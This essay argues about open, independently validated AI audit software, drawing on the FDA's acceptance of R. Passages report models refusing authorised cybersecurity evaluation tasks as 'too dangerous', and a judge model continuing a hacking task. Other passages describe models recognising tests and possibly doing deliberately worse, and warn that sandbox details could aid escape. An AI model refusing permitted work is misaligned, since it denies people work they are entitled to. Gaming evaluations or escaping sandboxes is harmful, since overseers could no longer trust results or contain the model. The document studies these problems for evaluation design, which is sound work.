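# Should the software used to audit AI models be open source and independently validated?

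## What an AI audit runs on, and how a drug trial's results are checked

In an AI audit, an outside party checks a developer's claims about an AI model or about the developer's safety practices. Audits usually include evaluations, which are scored tests, under set conditions, of what a model can do or tends to do. The software that runs an evaluation is called an evaluation harness. It loads the tasks, calls the model, records the exchange and computes the score. Much of what an auditor reports therefore passes through the harness.

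Drug regulation has faced a question similar to whether AI audit software should be open source and tested by someone other than its maker. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States sends trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and those results also come from a computer program. For decades that program was usually SAS, a closed-source commercial statistics program that users pay the SAS Institute to license. Drug companies have begun to use R in their FDA submissions. R is a free, open-source language for statistics, and anyone can extend it by writing an add-on, known as a package. The regulators' acceptance of R is probably the closest precedent for AI auditing, though the two fields check different things.

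### One AI evaluation, from task to score

Developers test their own AI models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test them, as do outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK institute argued that a third party can verify a company's claims without the company's conflict of interest. It also thought the science was too young for such tests to certify a system as safe, and it warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

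The institute writes its tests in Inspect, a harness it released in April 2024. According to Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), Inspect carries the MIT licence, a short, permissive open-source licence. The current documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations and support for over 20 model providers. Every evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

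The dataset holds the test items. Each has an input, which goes to the model, and a target, which is the right answer or guidance for grading. An earlier edition of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation used very simple items. In one short story, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to work out where she will look for it, with "pantry" as the target.

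Real audits use harder items. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) followed one such evaluation through Inspect from beginning to end. The team came from the British and American institutes, METR and several other organisations. The evaluation tested how well a model performs cybersecurity tasks, with items from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges from four "capture the flag" competitions. In these challenges, the player searches a practice computer system for a secret string of characters, the flag.

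The solver is the code that runs the model. For the sweater question, it can make a single call that sends the input and collects the reply. A capture-the-flag task needs a loop in which the model proposes a command, the harness runs it inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the output goes back to the model, until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. Dubois and colleagues gave the model a Linux sandbox and tools for running Bash and Python commands. They allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, with no cap on the number of actions or on time. The instructions described the work as cybersecurity tasks and did not mention an evaluation.

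Choices like these are part of the test. The capture-the-flag example in the Inspect documentation gives the model three tries at submitting the flag, while Dubois and colleagues allowed unlimited tries. A model that tends to submit guesses would score higher with unlimited tries, even if it were no more skilled.

The scorer then decides whether an attempt counts as a success. For a flag, the scorer in the documentation checks whether the right string appears in the submitted answer. Free text is harder to score. A program that compares characters would reject "3+2x" when the target is "2x+3", even though the answer is correct. Inspect can use an AI model, called a judge model, to score such answers. Unless the user names a different judge, the model under test grades its own answers. The institute's 2024 account describes a more careful process for its own question sets, in which domain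 experts write the grading rubrics and staff calibrate the automatic grader against scores from human experts.

Inspect writes a log as it runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page lists the log's contents: the task, the model and its settings, any errors, the overall results, and the input, output, target and score for each item. Its transcript stores the model's inputs, outputs and actions. To save space, the log by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and any calls that failed. People can also change scores after manual review, using an Inspect function that has fields for the editor's name and reason and preserves the earlier value.

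The last step is to calculate a score. Dubois and colleagues ran the 40 challenges ten times each, for a total of 400 attempts, each of which passed or failed. The simplest overall score is the number of passes divided by 400, but somebody still has to decide which attempts to count. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* page describes one command that excludes chosen attempts from a finished run's metrics and another that scores them as empty attempts. Suppose a model passes 100 times and the sandbox crashes on 40 of the other 300 attempts. The score is 25% (100/400) if the crashes count as failures and about 28% (100/360) if they are left out.

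In the actual run, scores were lower than the team had expected. A pass rate doesn't show why it is low, so they read transcripts. In several low-scoring attempts, the model had declined to take key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous", or had stopped partway. The team then searched the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this found only a few of the refusals because the models worded them in different ways. So they built a scanner, a program that looks for a pattern in transcripts, and had a judge model sort each attempt into one of four classes, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the judge sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so the team had to reword the judge's instructions.

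They concluded that refusals were probably affecting the results. The scorer had worked correctly, since an attempt without a flag is a failure. But the score partly measured the model's willingness to try, so a reader who took it as a measure of hacking skill would have misread it. The UK AI Security Institute now offers ready-made scanners for refusals, command errors and signs that a model has detected it is being tested. The scanners can process thousands of transcripts in parallel.

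### One trial result, from patient to regulator

A drug trial has its own chain of software. Doctors and other staff at the trial sites record each patient's visits, measurements and side effects on case report forms for the sponsor, the company that runs the trial and submits the results. The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) describes what should happen to the data next. The sponsor arranges the raw data in tabulation data sets, one for each kind of information, such as laboratory results or adverse events. From these it derives analysis data sets, which are structured for the statistical analysis and can include estimates for missing values. Statistical programs read the analysis data sets and produce the tables and figures of the study report.

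The FDA recommends that sponsors submit the data sets with their report, along with the source code for the analysis data sets and for the tables and figures on the drug's main measures of benefit. It also recommends a reviewer's guide that orients FDA staff in the analysis data and names the software version and operating system. These recommendations are not binding in themselves. The June edition of the FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026) allows a sponsor to take another approach if it satisfies the law.

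Ordinary submissions are confidential, but a complete example is public. The R Consortium, a non-profit group that supports R, has sent the FDA a series of pilot submissions to show how a trial analysis done in R can be submitted. Its *Analysis Data Reviewer’s Guide* for the fifth pilot describes a trial of a skin patch containing the drug xanomeline, for people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. The trial plan called for 300 patients in three groups, one on placebo, over 26 weeks.

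The trial's main result is the change in patients' scores on the ADAS-Cog, a test of memory and thinking, from the start to week 24.

1. The patients' answers sit in a tabulation data set for questionnaires.
2. A program called adadas.r turns them into an analysis data set with rows for each patient, test item and visit. It assigns each visit to a planned time point by its date.
3. A second program, tlf-primary.r, selects the relevant patients and rows and writes the table for the main result.

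If a patient has no score at week 24, the analysis uses their last available score. A different rule for missing scores could change the result for the same patients, much as an AI evaluation's result depends on how crashed attempts are handled.

The guide lists every program, the version of R (4.4.3) and the versions of 19 packages, and gives click-by-click installation instructions. The submission includes a file recording the exact package versions, which a tool named renv uses to install them on the reviewer's computer. This may take ten minutes or longer. The reviewer then runs the programs in order and compares the output with the sponsor's tables.

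An agency statistician may re-run the sponsor's programs. One of the R Consortium's principles for the pilots is that FDA staff take part in reproducing the results, but the pilots are demonstration projects and don't show how often reviewers re-run programs in an ordinary application. Reviewers who don't run the code can still read it to see how the sponsor calculated a particular p-value or confidence interval. The FDA also wants traceability, meaning that a reviewer should be able to follow a result from the table back through the data sets to the original forms. The agency warns that its review "may be compromised" if that path breaks. An AI auditor would likewise want to trace a score back to the transcripts, the test items and the version of the harness.

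Sponsors also run automatic checks on the format of their data. In the fifth pilot, the team stored its data in a version of a new file format that its checking program, Pinnacle 21, could not yet read. At the FDA's request, the team tried two workarounds. When it converted the files to the older standard format, the program found no issues. When it put the same data into an earlier version of the new format, the program raised 180 flags, 155 of them for variable labels that did not match the standard. These checks cover the format of the data, so a clean result does not prove that the analysis is right.

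### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Software is open source if its licence lets anyone read, run, change and redistribute the code. The licence on the harness need not cover the test items, so an evaluator can keep those secret and publish everything else.

Software is validated if documented evidence shows that it does what its intended use requires. Evidence for one use may not apply to another. For example, a scorer that recognises flags correctly may still be unable to grade an essay on laboratory safety.

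A result is reproducible if another party, given the same materials, gets the same result within a stated tolerance. In drug regulation the materials are the stored data and the programs, since nobody treats the patients again. For an AI evaluation, reproduction could mean scoring the stored transcripts again or running the model again. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the tolerance for a new run must allow for that variation.

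Independence means freedom from influence by the party being judged. The auditor, the owner of the test software and the person who validates that software can each have it or lack it. For the validation to be independent, the validator should also be someone other than the software's maker. Even an auditor with no ties to any AI company is a poor choice to certify test software that the auditor wrote.

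Each property can hold while the other three fail:

- **Open source only:** an AI company publishes its harness, but nobody has tested the scorer, which rejects some correct answers, and nobody kept the records behind the published scores.
- **Validated only:** an AI company tests its in-house harness thoroughly for its intended use, documents the tests, and shows outsiders neither the code nor the transcripts.
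- **Reproducible only:** two teams at an AI company run the same closed, untested scorer on the same transcripts and get the same wrong total.
- **Independent only:** an auditor with no ties to the developer grades the answers with a private, untested script and throws away the transcripts.

### The argument for open and independently validated audit software

The case has four premises.

1. An audit's verdict depends on software that can be wrong without showing it.
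2. Outsiders find such errors only if they can inspect the code and the records.
3. Inspection is not enough, so someone other than the maker must test the software for its intended use.
4. These checks must survive a change of owner and pressure from the audited company.

The conclusion is that audit software should be open source and independently validated.

Software can be wrong without showing it when a fault produces plausible-looking output. The UK AI Security Institute's public changelog for Inspect lists a fix for a minor fault of this kind. Inspect used to read truncated log files as empty, and it now raises an error.

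A person can accept some of these premises without the others. Someone who believes that outside testers can catch the errors without public code will accept closed software if the testing is thorough. Someone who trusts many readers to find the errors will want the code published and may think formal validation isn't worth the expense. The requirement about owners and pressure covers the future as well as the present. A harness that is open and well tested today could still fail it if a later owner closed new versions, or if the only people able to maintain the tests depended on an AI company for their income.

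## How drug regulators came to accept R

SAS became the usual program for drug submissions although no FDA rule required it, as many people in the industry believed one did. In a talk to R users, *Use of R in Clinical Trials and Industry-Sponsored Medical Research*, Schwartz (2007) described a mistaken perception that SAS was the gold standard and perhaps the only program the FDA accepted. Six years later, José Pinheiro of the drug company Janssen was still rebutting claims that the FDA took only SAS submissions and that nobody could validate R code, according to Rickert (2013) in *R, drug development and the FDA*. In a later online discussion, *Will the FDA accept data and analyses*, a speaker reported that several people at a programmers' conference were "shocked that the FDA took R code".

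Companies that knew better had other reasons to stay with SAS. Their statisticians had used it for whole careers, the process worked, and they feared that even a small change would bring extra scrutiny. The worst outcome was a "refusal to file", in which the FDA declines to review an application because of its deficiencies. PHUSE, in *Regulatory Acceptance*, suggested that this fear may explain why no company wanted to go first. (PHUSE is an industry association for people who work with clinical trial data.)

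R first spread in work that had no established tool. Pinheiro thought that by 2013 companies probably used R more than SAS across drug development, largely because simulation had become a daily part of designing drugs. They still very rarely used R in submissions to regulators.

The FDA's own statisticians were already using R. The agency cleared it for its computers in 2004, though only in the releases then available, and cleared it more broadly in early 2007, according to *Using R*, a talk by the FDA statistician Mat Soukup in the same conference session as Schwartz's. That year his colleague Joy Mele used R for the agency's analysis of the safety of the diabetes drug Avandia. Schwartz thought that choice "speaks volumes", in a message that Jones (2009) reposted as *R, clinical trials and the FDA*. In 2013 a speaker from Eli Lilly said that his company did its submissions in SAS "and the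 FDA uses R to check them". By 2018 FDA staff were making extensive use of RStudio, a program for writing R code, according to the agency's Paul Schuette in *Using R in a Regulatory Environment*.

### What the rules asked for

One source of the worry about R was a rule the FDA issued in March 1997, Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. It sets the conditions under which the agency treats electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper records and handwritten signatures. The conditions include validating computer systems and keeping audit trails, which are time-stamped logs of changes to a record.

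Some companies read the rule broadly, and critics told the FDA that such readings raised costs and discouraged new technology. The agency withdrew several draft guides and announced a narrow reading in *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003). Under that reading, a record that a company uses to generate a submission, but does not submit, falls outside Part 11 unless another rule requires the company to keep it and the company keeps it electronically. The FDA also said it did not intend to enforce Part 11's own validation requirements while it re-examined the rule. It still advised companies to base the extent of their validation on a documented risk assessment. A word processor used only to write procedures, for example, would not need validation.

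This means that Part 11 mostly doesn't apply to statistical software. The rule covers a database that stores patients' answers to a memory test, because those answers are trial records, but a program that averages them usually doesn't hold the official record. *Developing a Risk-based Approach for Assessing R Package Accuracy* (Bargo, Manitz and colleagues) distinguishes applications that collect data from those that support decisions or reports, and puts R mostly in the second group. It adds that parts of the rule do apply when a company uses R within a validated system. The data that R produces can also fall under the rule. The FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) keeps the narrow reading, but it covers records that sponsors submit electronically, including the analysis data sets.

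According to SmartData Collective, some people argued that Part 11 did not apply to any program used purely for statistical analysis, including SAS, so their argument did not depend on R's licence.

E9, a 1998 guideline on the statistics of clinical trials, does address statistical software. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, in which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. E9 asks that software for data management and statistical analysis be reliable, and that documentation of appropriate testing be available. It applies to both free and paid software, and doesn't specify who should do the testing or how much is enough.

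But SAS users could meet that request more easily. Companies that buy commercial software commonly audit the vendor's internal testing and, if satisfied, may treat the vendor as trusted. Bargo and colleagues judged such audits impractical for open-source software, although a company can study whatever the developers publish about their methods. The rule was neutral, but it still favoured SAS because companies using R had to assemble more of the evidence themselves.

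In 2007, Soukup told R users that an FDA reviewer might want to know which R functions a sponsor had used, whether they came with R or from a user-contributed package, whether anyone had validated them, and whether the FDA could repeat the validation tests. He said that no regulation prohibited R, but that a company using R functions without proper validation did so at its own risk. He thought a public list of validated functions would go beyond the standards of the time.

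### The FDA's statement of May 2015

Soukup's slides carried a disclaimer that the views were his own. The FDA stated its own position on 6 May 2015, in the four-sentence *Statistical Software Clarifying Statement*.

The FDA wrote in the page's opening sentence that it "does not require use of any specific software for statistical analyses", and added that Title 21, including Part 11, does not explicitly discuss statistical software. This contradicted the belief that the FDA required SAS, but it gave R no special standing. The page does not mention SAS, R or open source.

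The FDA then asked sponsors to fully document their statistical software in the submission, including the version and build (the particular compiled copy of a version). Different versions of a program can give different results, so a reviewer repeating an analysis needs to know which one the sponsor ran.

The FDA then repeated E9's sentence about reliability and testing word for word. Like the FDA's other recommendations, it is not binding, but a company that wants its drug approved has good reason to comply.

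Finally, the agency encouraged sponsors to consult its review teams, especially its statisticians, early in a product's development about the choice and suitability of their software. A company can therefore learn of an objection long before it files. The offer also implies that a review team might find a program unsuitable for some purpose, so the statement does not approve all software for every use. When Novo Nordisk later described its R filing, its staff warned that what regulators had told them would not apply to all projects.

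The FDA's statement mainly made official what individual employees had already been saying. PHUSE counts more than 15 years of messages from FDA staff that the agency could not endorse any particular software.

### Shared documents and test submissions

Users of R had meanwhile begun to write the paperwork that a software vendor would normally supply, starting at an R conference in Vienna in 2006. Schwartz drafted a guidance document with Frank Harrell of Vanderbilt University and Tony Rossini of Novartis. The R Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind R, approved it in July 2007. The foundation's board unanimously adopted an updated version the next year, as Maechler (2008) announced in *R Foundation adopts Certification/Validation document*.

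The document describes how R's core developers control versions, test releases and fix bugs, and it goes through the technical requirements of Part 11 one by one. The developers did not have to change any of their procedures for it. Schwartz doubted that Part 11 applied to a purely statistical program, but observed that most decision makers wanted to see documentation of compliance anyway. The document's main readers were managers inside drug companies, and colleagues in industry later told Schwartz that it had helped in their internal discussions and calmed many fears.

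It covered only the packages that come with R, not the thousands that other people contribute, and it left each company to validate R for its own use. In 2018 people from across the industry founded the R Validation Hub, which the R Consortium funds, to work out a common way of judging contributed packages by the risk they pose.

The R Consortium's public test submissions to the FDA followed from 2021. In December 2023 Schuette, in *Open-source software for regulatory submissions and regulatory environments*, set out the purposes of the first four, and the R Consortium's news list dates the later ones:

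- Pilot 1, in 2021, consisted of tables, graphs and analyses that the team made in R from existing analysis data sets.
- Pilot 2, complete by December 2023, added an interactive application, so that a reviewer could explore results on screen.
- Pilot 3, which the FDA had reviewed by August 2024, also used R for the earlier step of deriving the analysis data sets.
- Pilot 4, which had reached the FDA by October 2024, was a trial of ways to send the software environment along with the analysis. The options were a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and WebAssembly, which lets the program run in a web browser.
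- Pilot 5, which the team launched by February 2025, moved the data to a newer file format.

No real drug's approval depended on these submissions. PHUSE considered this a large part of their value, since it let companies and FDA staff find technical problems together without putting anyone's application at risk.

### What companies filed in R, and what they kept in SAS

The FDA probably approved at least one R-based filing before most of the pilots took place. In the R Consortium webinar *Using R in Regulatory Review*, the FDA reviewer Tae Hyun Jung described reviewing an R-based supplemental application, which is a request to change the terms of an existing approval. The application was approved using real-world evidence, which comes from sources such as patient records. PSI's *Video-on-Demand Library* (2022) lists Jung as a speaker on a July 2021 approval of this kind, for the use of the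 drug tacrolimus in lung transplants. This was probably the same filing.

Novo Nordisk's move to R is the best documented of the early cases. Three of the drug maker's employees described it in *Novo Nordisk's journey to an R based FDA submission* (2023), a webinar hosted by Posit, a company that sells R tools. When they joined in 2015, SAS dominated their department, and for some years they used R only on their own computers for work that regulators would never see. In 2019 management committed to reporting a trial in a language other than SAS. The team had no suitable computing system for R then and released its first one in 2020. It relied heavily on the R Validation Hub's recommendations when choosing packages. The team filed in early 2023 with the FDA, Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) and other regulators.

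The team set out to make tables identical to the ones the company already produced in SAS. That way, people using the tables didn't have to care which language had produced them, and the company's existing process for assembling reports still worked.

Accounts differ on how much of the filing was in R. A promotional page, Posit's *Novo Nordisk*, credits the company with "entirely open-source R-based tooling". Posit's invitation to the webinar says more precisely that R produced all the outputs but only "select" analysis data sets. PHUSE likewise describes a combination of SAS and R. The FDA sent the company requests for information. According to PHUSE, these requests were meant to clarify details and get the agency's computers to match the company's setup, and were not objections to open-source software.

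In December 2023, months after that filing, Schuette said the FDA's drug centre had yet to see a submission done completely in R. In an updated version of the talk in 2024, he said the centre "has just begun to deal with completely R based submissions".

Roche's application for the breast cancer drug inavolisib fits that timing. Roche submitted it in March 2024, and its American subsidiary announced the approval on 10 October (Genentech, 2024). Liu and Vadhavkar (2026), in *An End-to-End R-Based Pharmacokinetics (PK) Workflow for Regulatory Submission*, called the application the company's first end-to-end filing in R. To analyze how the body absorbs and clears the drug, their team used R to build the analysis data sets and make the tables, while a separate system calculated some of the measures of drug exposure. For the key data sets, programmers wrote a second set of programs in SAS, compared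 the results with R's and resolved every difference. Two programs in different languages are less likely to share a mistake, so SAS, which is closed source, served as a check on the open-source R.

The R side was not entirely open either. Roche staff told Posit (2024) that they had used one in-house package, though most of its functions came from a public package.

Johnson & Johnson built its analysis data sets in SAS, which its staff had long used, and made all tables, figures and listings in R. The R Consortium's *Johnson & Johnson's Success Story* (2025) reports that the FDA had approved one submission of this kind and was reviewing another in December 2025. The company used the reviewer's guide from Pilot 3 as the template for its own instructions to FDA staff. It also converted its R scripts to plain text files to meet the agency's filing rules. That step is no longer necessary because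 the FDA's August 2025 technical guide allows R file types.

FDA reviewers have used R in their own checks of some approved drugs. *Current Review of Open Source in New Drug Applications* (Bowsher, 2026) collects passages from the agency's published reviews. In a 2024 review of a Syndax drug, the statistical reviewer ran the analyses in R. In a 2026 review of a GlaxoSmithKline product, an FDA data scientist used R for an independent safety analysis. Bowsher, who works for Posit, did not count the reviews in which staff used other software, so his examples don't show how common the practice is.

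### Europe and Japan

E9 is an international guideline, so its guidance to use reliable, tested software also applies in Europe and Japan. In 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) added a notice on validating the computer systems used in trials. Its main point, quoted on the R Validation Hub's *Regulations* page, is that a sponsor may rely on the vendor's documentation if an assessment has found the vendor's work adequate, but may have to do more testing, depending on the risk.

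Roche submitted its R-based filing to the FDA, the EMA and China's regulator, but European regulators have been slower than the FDA to state a common position on particular programs. On 9 March 2026, a data steering group of the EMA and the national agencies recorded in its minutes that advice across their network on specific analysis software "would be beneficial" (EMA, 2026).

In Japan, the PMDA received Novo Nordisk's filing in 2023 but not Roche's. In 2026 it hosted a discussion of R, mainly among statistical programmers from drug companies and their contractors. The results, published in the PMDA's *The 10th Data Science Roundtable Discussion*, carry a notice that they are not any organisation's official position. One group concluded that SAS and R both require validation and quality control. Another asked whether companies could jointly fund the validation of R, and whether eliminating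 SAS completely was realistic. Participants also repeatedly listed comparison with SAS results as a way to check R, which a company could no longer do if it gave up SAS.

PHUSE also raised the difficulty that some agencies do not usually re-analyse a sponsor's data. Revolutions' *How R is used by the FDA for regulatory compliance* reported that the FDA's statisticians may use any suitable package to try to replicate the sponsor's conclusions. An agency that does not re-analyse the data has to rely more heavily on the sponsor's evidence that the software works.

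### Did regulators "approve" open source?

The FDA approved drugs whose sponsors had used R. People sometimes describe this history as regulators approving R, or open-source software in general, which overstates what the FDA did. When asked whether the FDA approves certain packages or versions over others, Roche's staff said that it doesn't and that the assessment is up to the sponsor.

In some reviews, the FDA calls a sponsor's software "acceptable". In a 2024 review of a Bristol Myers Squibb application, it agreed that the programs and versions behind a set of drug-exposure models were acceptable. That judgement covered only particular analyses in one application. Bowsher infers more broadly that the FDA accepts CRAN, the main public archive of R packages, as a standard source. The sentence he cites, from the inavolisib review, records only that analyses were performed using R with CRAN,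 not that the FDA had assessed the archive.

The FDA therefore accepts R only in the sense that sponsors may submit results computed in it, and staff will review them with the same expectations about documentation and testing that they have for any other program. This supports validating AI audit software more than it supports making it open source. The FDA recommends that sponsors submit their own analysis code, but it has never asked that the programming language be open source, and it also accepts results from SAS, which is proprietary.

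### How much of the change came from the FDA

The FDA removed the formal obstacle early, but companies took a long time to respond, so permission alone clearly wasn't enough. E9 dates from 1998, and FDA staff were speaking publicly about R by 2006. Novo Nordisk didn't file until 2023, eight years after the 2015 statement.

Companies did most of the work in between, building computing systems, choosing packages and retraining staff. They did much of it jointly, through the R Validation Hub, the pilots and the pharmaverse, a shared collection of R packages for trial reporting that Roche used for inavolisib. But the joint projects don't fully explain the move to R. Novo Nordisk's management made its commitment two years before the first pilot, so the pilots cannot have prompted it. The workforce was also changing. Schwartz predicted in 2007 that students trained on R would bring it into companies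 and agencies, and by 2023 Schuette reported that recent graduates tended to know open-source tools better than commercial ones. That would have pushed companies towards R even without any joint effort.

Besides permitting the use of R, the FDA had staff who reviewed the pilots, explained in public what they needed from sponsors, and knew R from their own work. Companies would have had much less reason to risk using R if the FDA had only published its 2015 statement and had nobody who could run an R program.

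The change is also incomplete. *How R pharma?* (Knoph and Farrugia, 2024) presented a survey of many of the 20 largest drug companies. Asked when they aimed to make a first deliverable and a full submission in R, about half did not disclose a target.

Joint work probably helped most with companies' fear of going first, because the pilots let them share the risk of testing the FDA's response. A company that tested it alone with a real application would have carried all the risk, while its competitors learned from the result.

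## Which parts of an audit tool need to be open

The argument for open audit software depends on the premise that outsiders can find errors only if they can inspect the code and the records. FDA reviewers can inspect both, but the public usually can't see either. So the outsiders could be the general public or a single reviewer who has agreed to keep the material confidential, and they could differ for each part of an audit tool. The program that runs a test can probably be public, for example, even if only reviewers see the questions because publishing them could ruin the test.

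### Three degrees of openness

The most open software is public under an open-source licence, as Inspect is.

The owner of an audit tool can also publish its code but keep the right to decide who may run or redistribute it. A reader could still notice that a scorer rejects correct answers. But another auditor would need the owner's permission to use a repaired version, and anyone not allowed to run the code would have to find its faults by reading alone.

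Under confidential disclosure, the owner shows the code only to a chosen reviewer, so the public depends on that reviewer's skill and honesty.

Test items can be partly open. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) has one category for tests that publish their questions without the answers, and another for tests that only researchers can obtain.

### Confidential code at the FDA

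Many drug companies write R packages for their own use and don't want competitors to see them. An FDA reviewer who wants to re-run an analysis needs those packages. Programmers normally share a package by uploading a compressed file to a repository such as CRAN or GitHub. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues explained why this didn't work for submissions in *Electronic common technical document submission with analysis using R* (2023). The FDA did not accept the compressed files, security and compliance rules made it hard to pass confidential material through a repository, and a submission that relied on a repository would not be self-contained.

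Their solution was pkglite, a free tool that turns one or more R packages into a single plain text file. The sponsor includes this file in the submission and adds instructions to the reviewer's guide. The reviewer runs a command to rebuild and install the packages, then runs the analysis scripts. The R Consortium's working group used pkglite in its first two pilots, and an FDA reviewer reproduced the results of the first.

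In August 2025 the FDA made the transfer simpler. *Minutes 2025-08-01* (Nantz, 2025) records a meeting where FDA staff and company programmers discussed the obstacles. The agency's portal changed capital letters in file names to lower case, but an R package won't build unless files such as DESCRIPTION keep their exact names. Packages also contain so many file types that listing them all might be impractical. At the time, the FDA's *Specifications for File Format Types Using eCTD Specifications* (2025) allowed .zip files only for grouping large sets of heart recordings. (The eCTD is the standard electronic format for drug applications.) The version history in the FDA's *eCTD Submission Standards for eCTD v3.2.2 and Regional M1* shows that the agency updated the file format specifications on 20 August. Sponsors can now send a non-public package as an ordinary .zip file, according to the R Consortium's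 *Expanded FDA eCTD File Format Support for R Packages* (2025).

The working group still strongly recommends publishing packages where feasible, because reviewers can then download and check everything a package depends on, and more people test it. The FDA does not require publication.

The drug case therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument uses. Someone outside the company must be able to read and run the code, but a reviewer bound to secrecy can be enough.

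AI auditors can't copy the arrangement directly. In a drug application, the company under review owns the confidential code and wants to keep it from competitors, whereas an AI auditor owns the test and has to keep some of it from the company under review. Someone other than the auditor and the developer therefore has to review those parts in confidence, because otherwise nobody is checking the auditor.

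### Code, scorers and records

Harness code is the easiest part to publish. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that before Inspect had a shared collection of ready-made tests, organisations kept their own versions of the same tests to themselves, which meant duplicated work and little peer review. Inspect now has more than 240 contributors, according to *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months.

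Publishing a general harness does little harm because it contains no test answers. Publishing the details of a sandbox may carry some risk, since they could help a model or a person look for a way out. UK AISI promises to publish its methods and infrastructure only "where we can".

A scorer usually has a general part and a part specific to each test item. In a capture-the-flag test, the code that compares two strings can be public, but the flag can't. Coding tests are harder to divide because each task has its own checks, and someone who reads them learns much of what the answer must do. Keeping a scorer secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for faults, and they have found serious ones in public scorers.

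When a judge model does the scoring, readers need to know which model it was and what instructions it had. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use software tools and had three judge models score every task. A model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the judge. However, a developer could use a published judge prompt to train a model to score higher without getting better at the task. Publishing general instructions is probably worth that risk. A rubric for a particular question often contains the answer, so it should be as secret as the question.

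Transcripts can show why a score is low, as they did when Dubois and colleagues found refusals in their hacking test. But they also contain the test items and the model's replies, so an auditor who publishes all the transcripts also publishes the test. Confidential disclosure therefore suits transcripts better.

Auditors can easily publish their results, even when everything behind them is secret. They should also publish the test conditions, which they often leave out. Two coders read 41 documents for *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026). About half were evaluation papers, and the rest were releases from seven organisations. Only 13% of the documents reported how much effort the testers had allowed the model, such as the number of attempts. The coders often disagreed, so the figure is rough.

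### What happens to public test items

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published tests and their answers. A model can then score well from memory, a problem researchers call contamination.

SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. It consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public code, and a model has to repair the code so that it passes a set of checks. The AI company OpenAI released the set in 2024, and other developers widely adopted it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested what models remembered.

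OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the answers and had up to 15 turns to get each model to reveal them. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer itself. Each of the three models reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned the repair with the correct line numbers.

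This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected. It stopped reporting results on the set, partly because of this exposure and partly because many of the checks were faulty. It also advised test makers to protect their files with passwords, and developers to filter their training data for canary strings, unique markers that identify test material.

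Researchers estimate the effect on scores by comparing public items with private ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's inflation gap as its score on the public test minus its score on a control set of unreleased tasks of similar difficulty. It cites a 2024 experiment with 20 models, some of which scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public test.

Newer measurements vary widely:

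- **Mixed reasoning:** *GIM* (2026) compared public and private results for 47 model configurations. The two sets of ability estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and the typical difference was well below the measurement error.
- **Medical policy:** *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical policy, with 30 public items and 112 private ones. The models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public items, and only seven scored higher on them. The public items may simply have been harder, and the benchmark's own documentation says that the comparison is not a test of contamination.
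- **Programming:** Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, reported that GPT-5 solved 41.8% of 731 public tasks and 15.7% of 276 private ones. The private tasks came from the commercial code of start-up companies, so they differed in kind from the public tasks. Most of that gap could be a difference in difficulty.

Contamination of old, popular tests is well established, but its effect on scores is hard to separate from differences between the items. A test's age probably matters a great deal. The tasks behind SWE-bench Verified had been public since 2023, while *GIM* and *AusClinBench* date from 2026, so few of the models they tested are likely to have trained on their public items. A small gap in a new test is therefore weak evidence that the gap will stay small.

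Deng and colleagues took their public tasks only from code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. OpenAI later found some contamination in these tasks too, though it was rarer and no model reproduced a complete repair. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rates on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Without results on a matched private set, nobody can tell how much of that rise came from exposure to the tasks.

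### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have emerged naturally. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model.

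The measure was the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. The experiment measured how well models can recognize tests when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether it changes their behavior.

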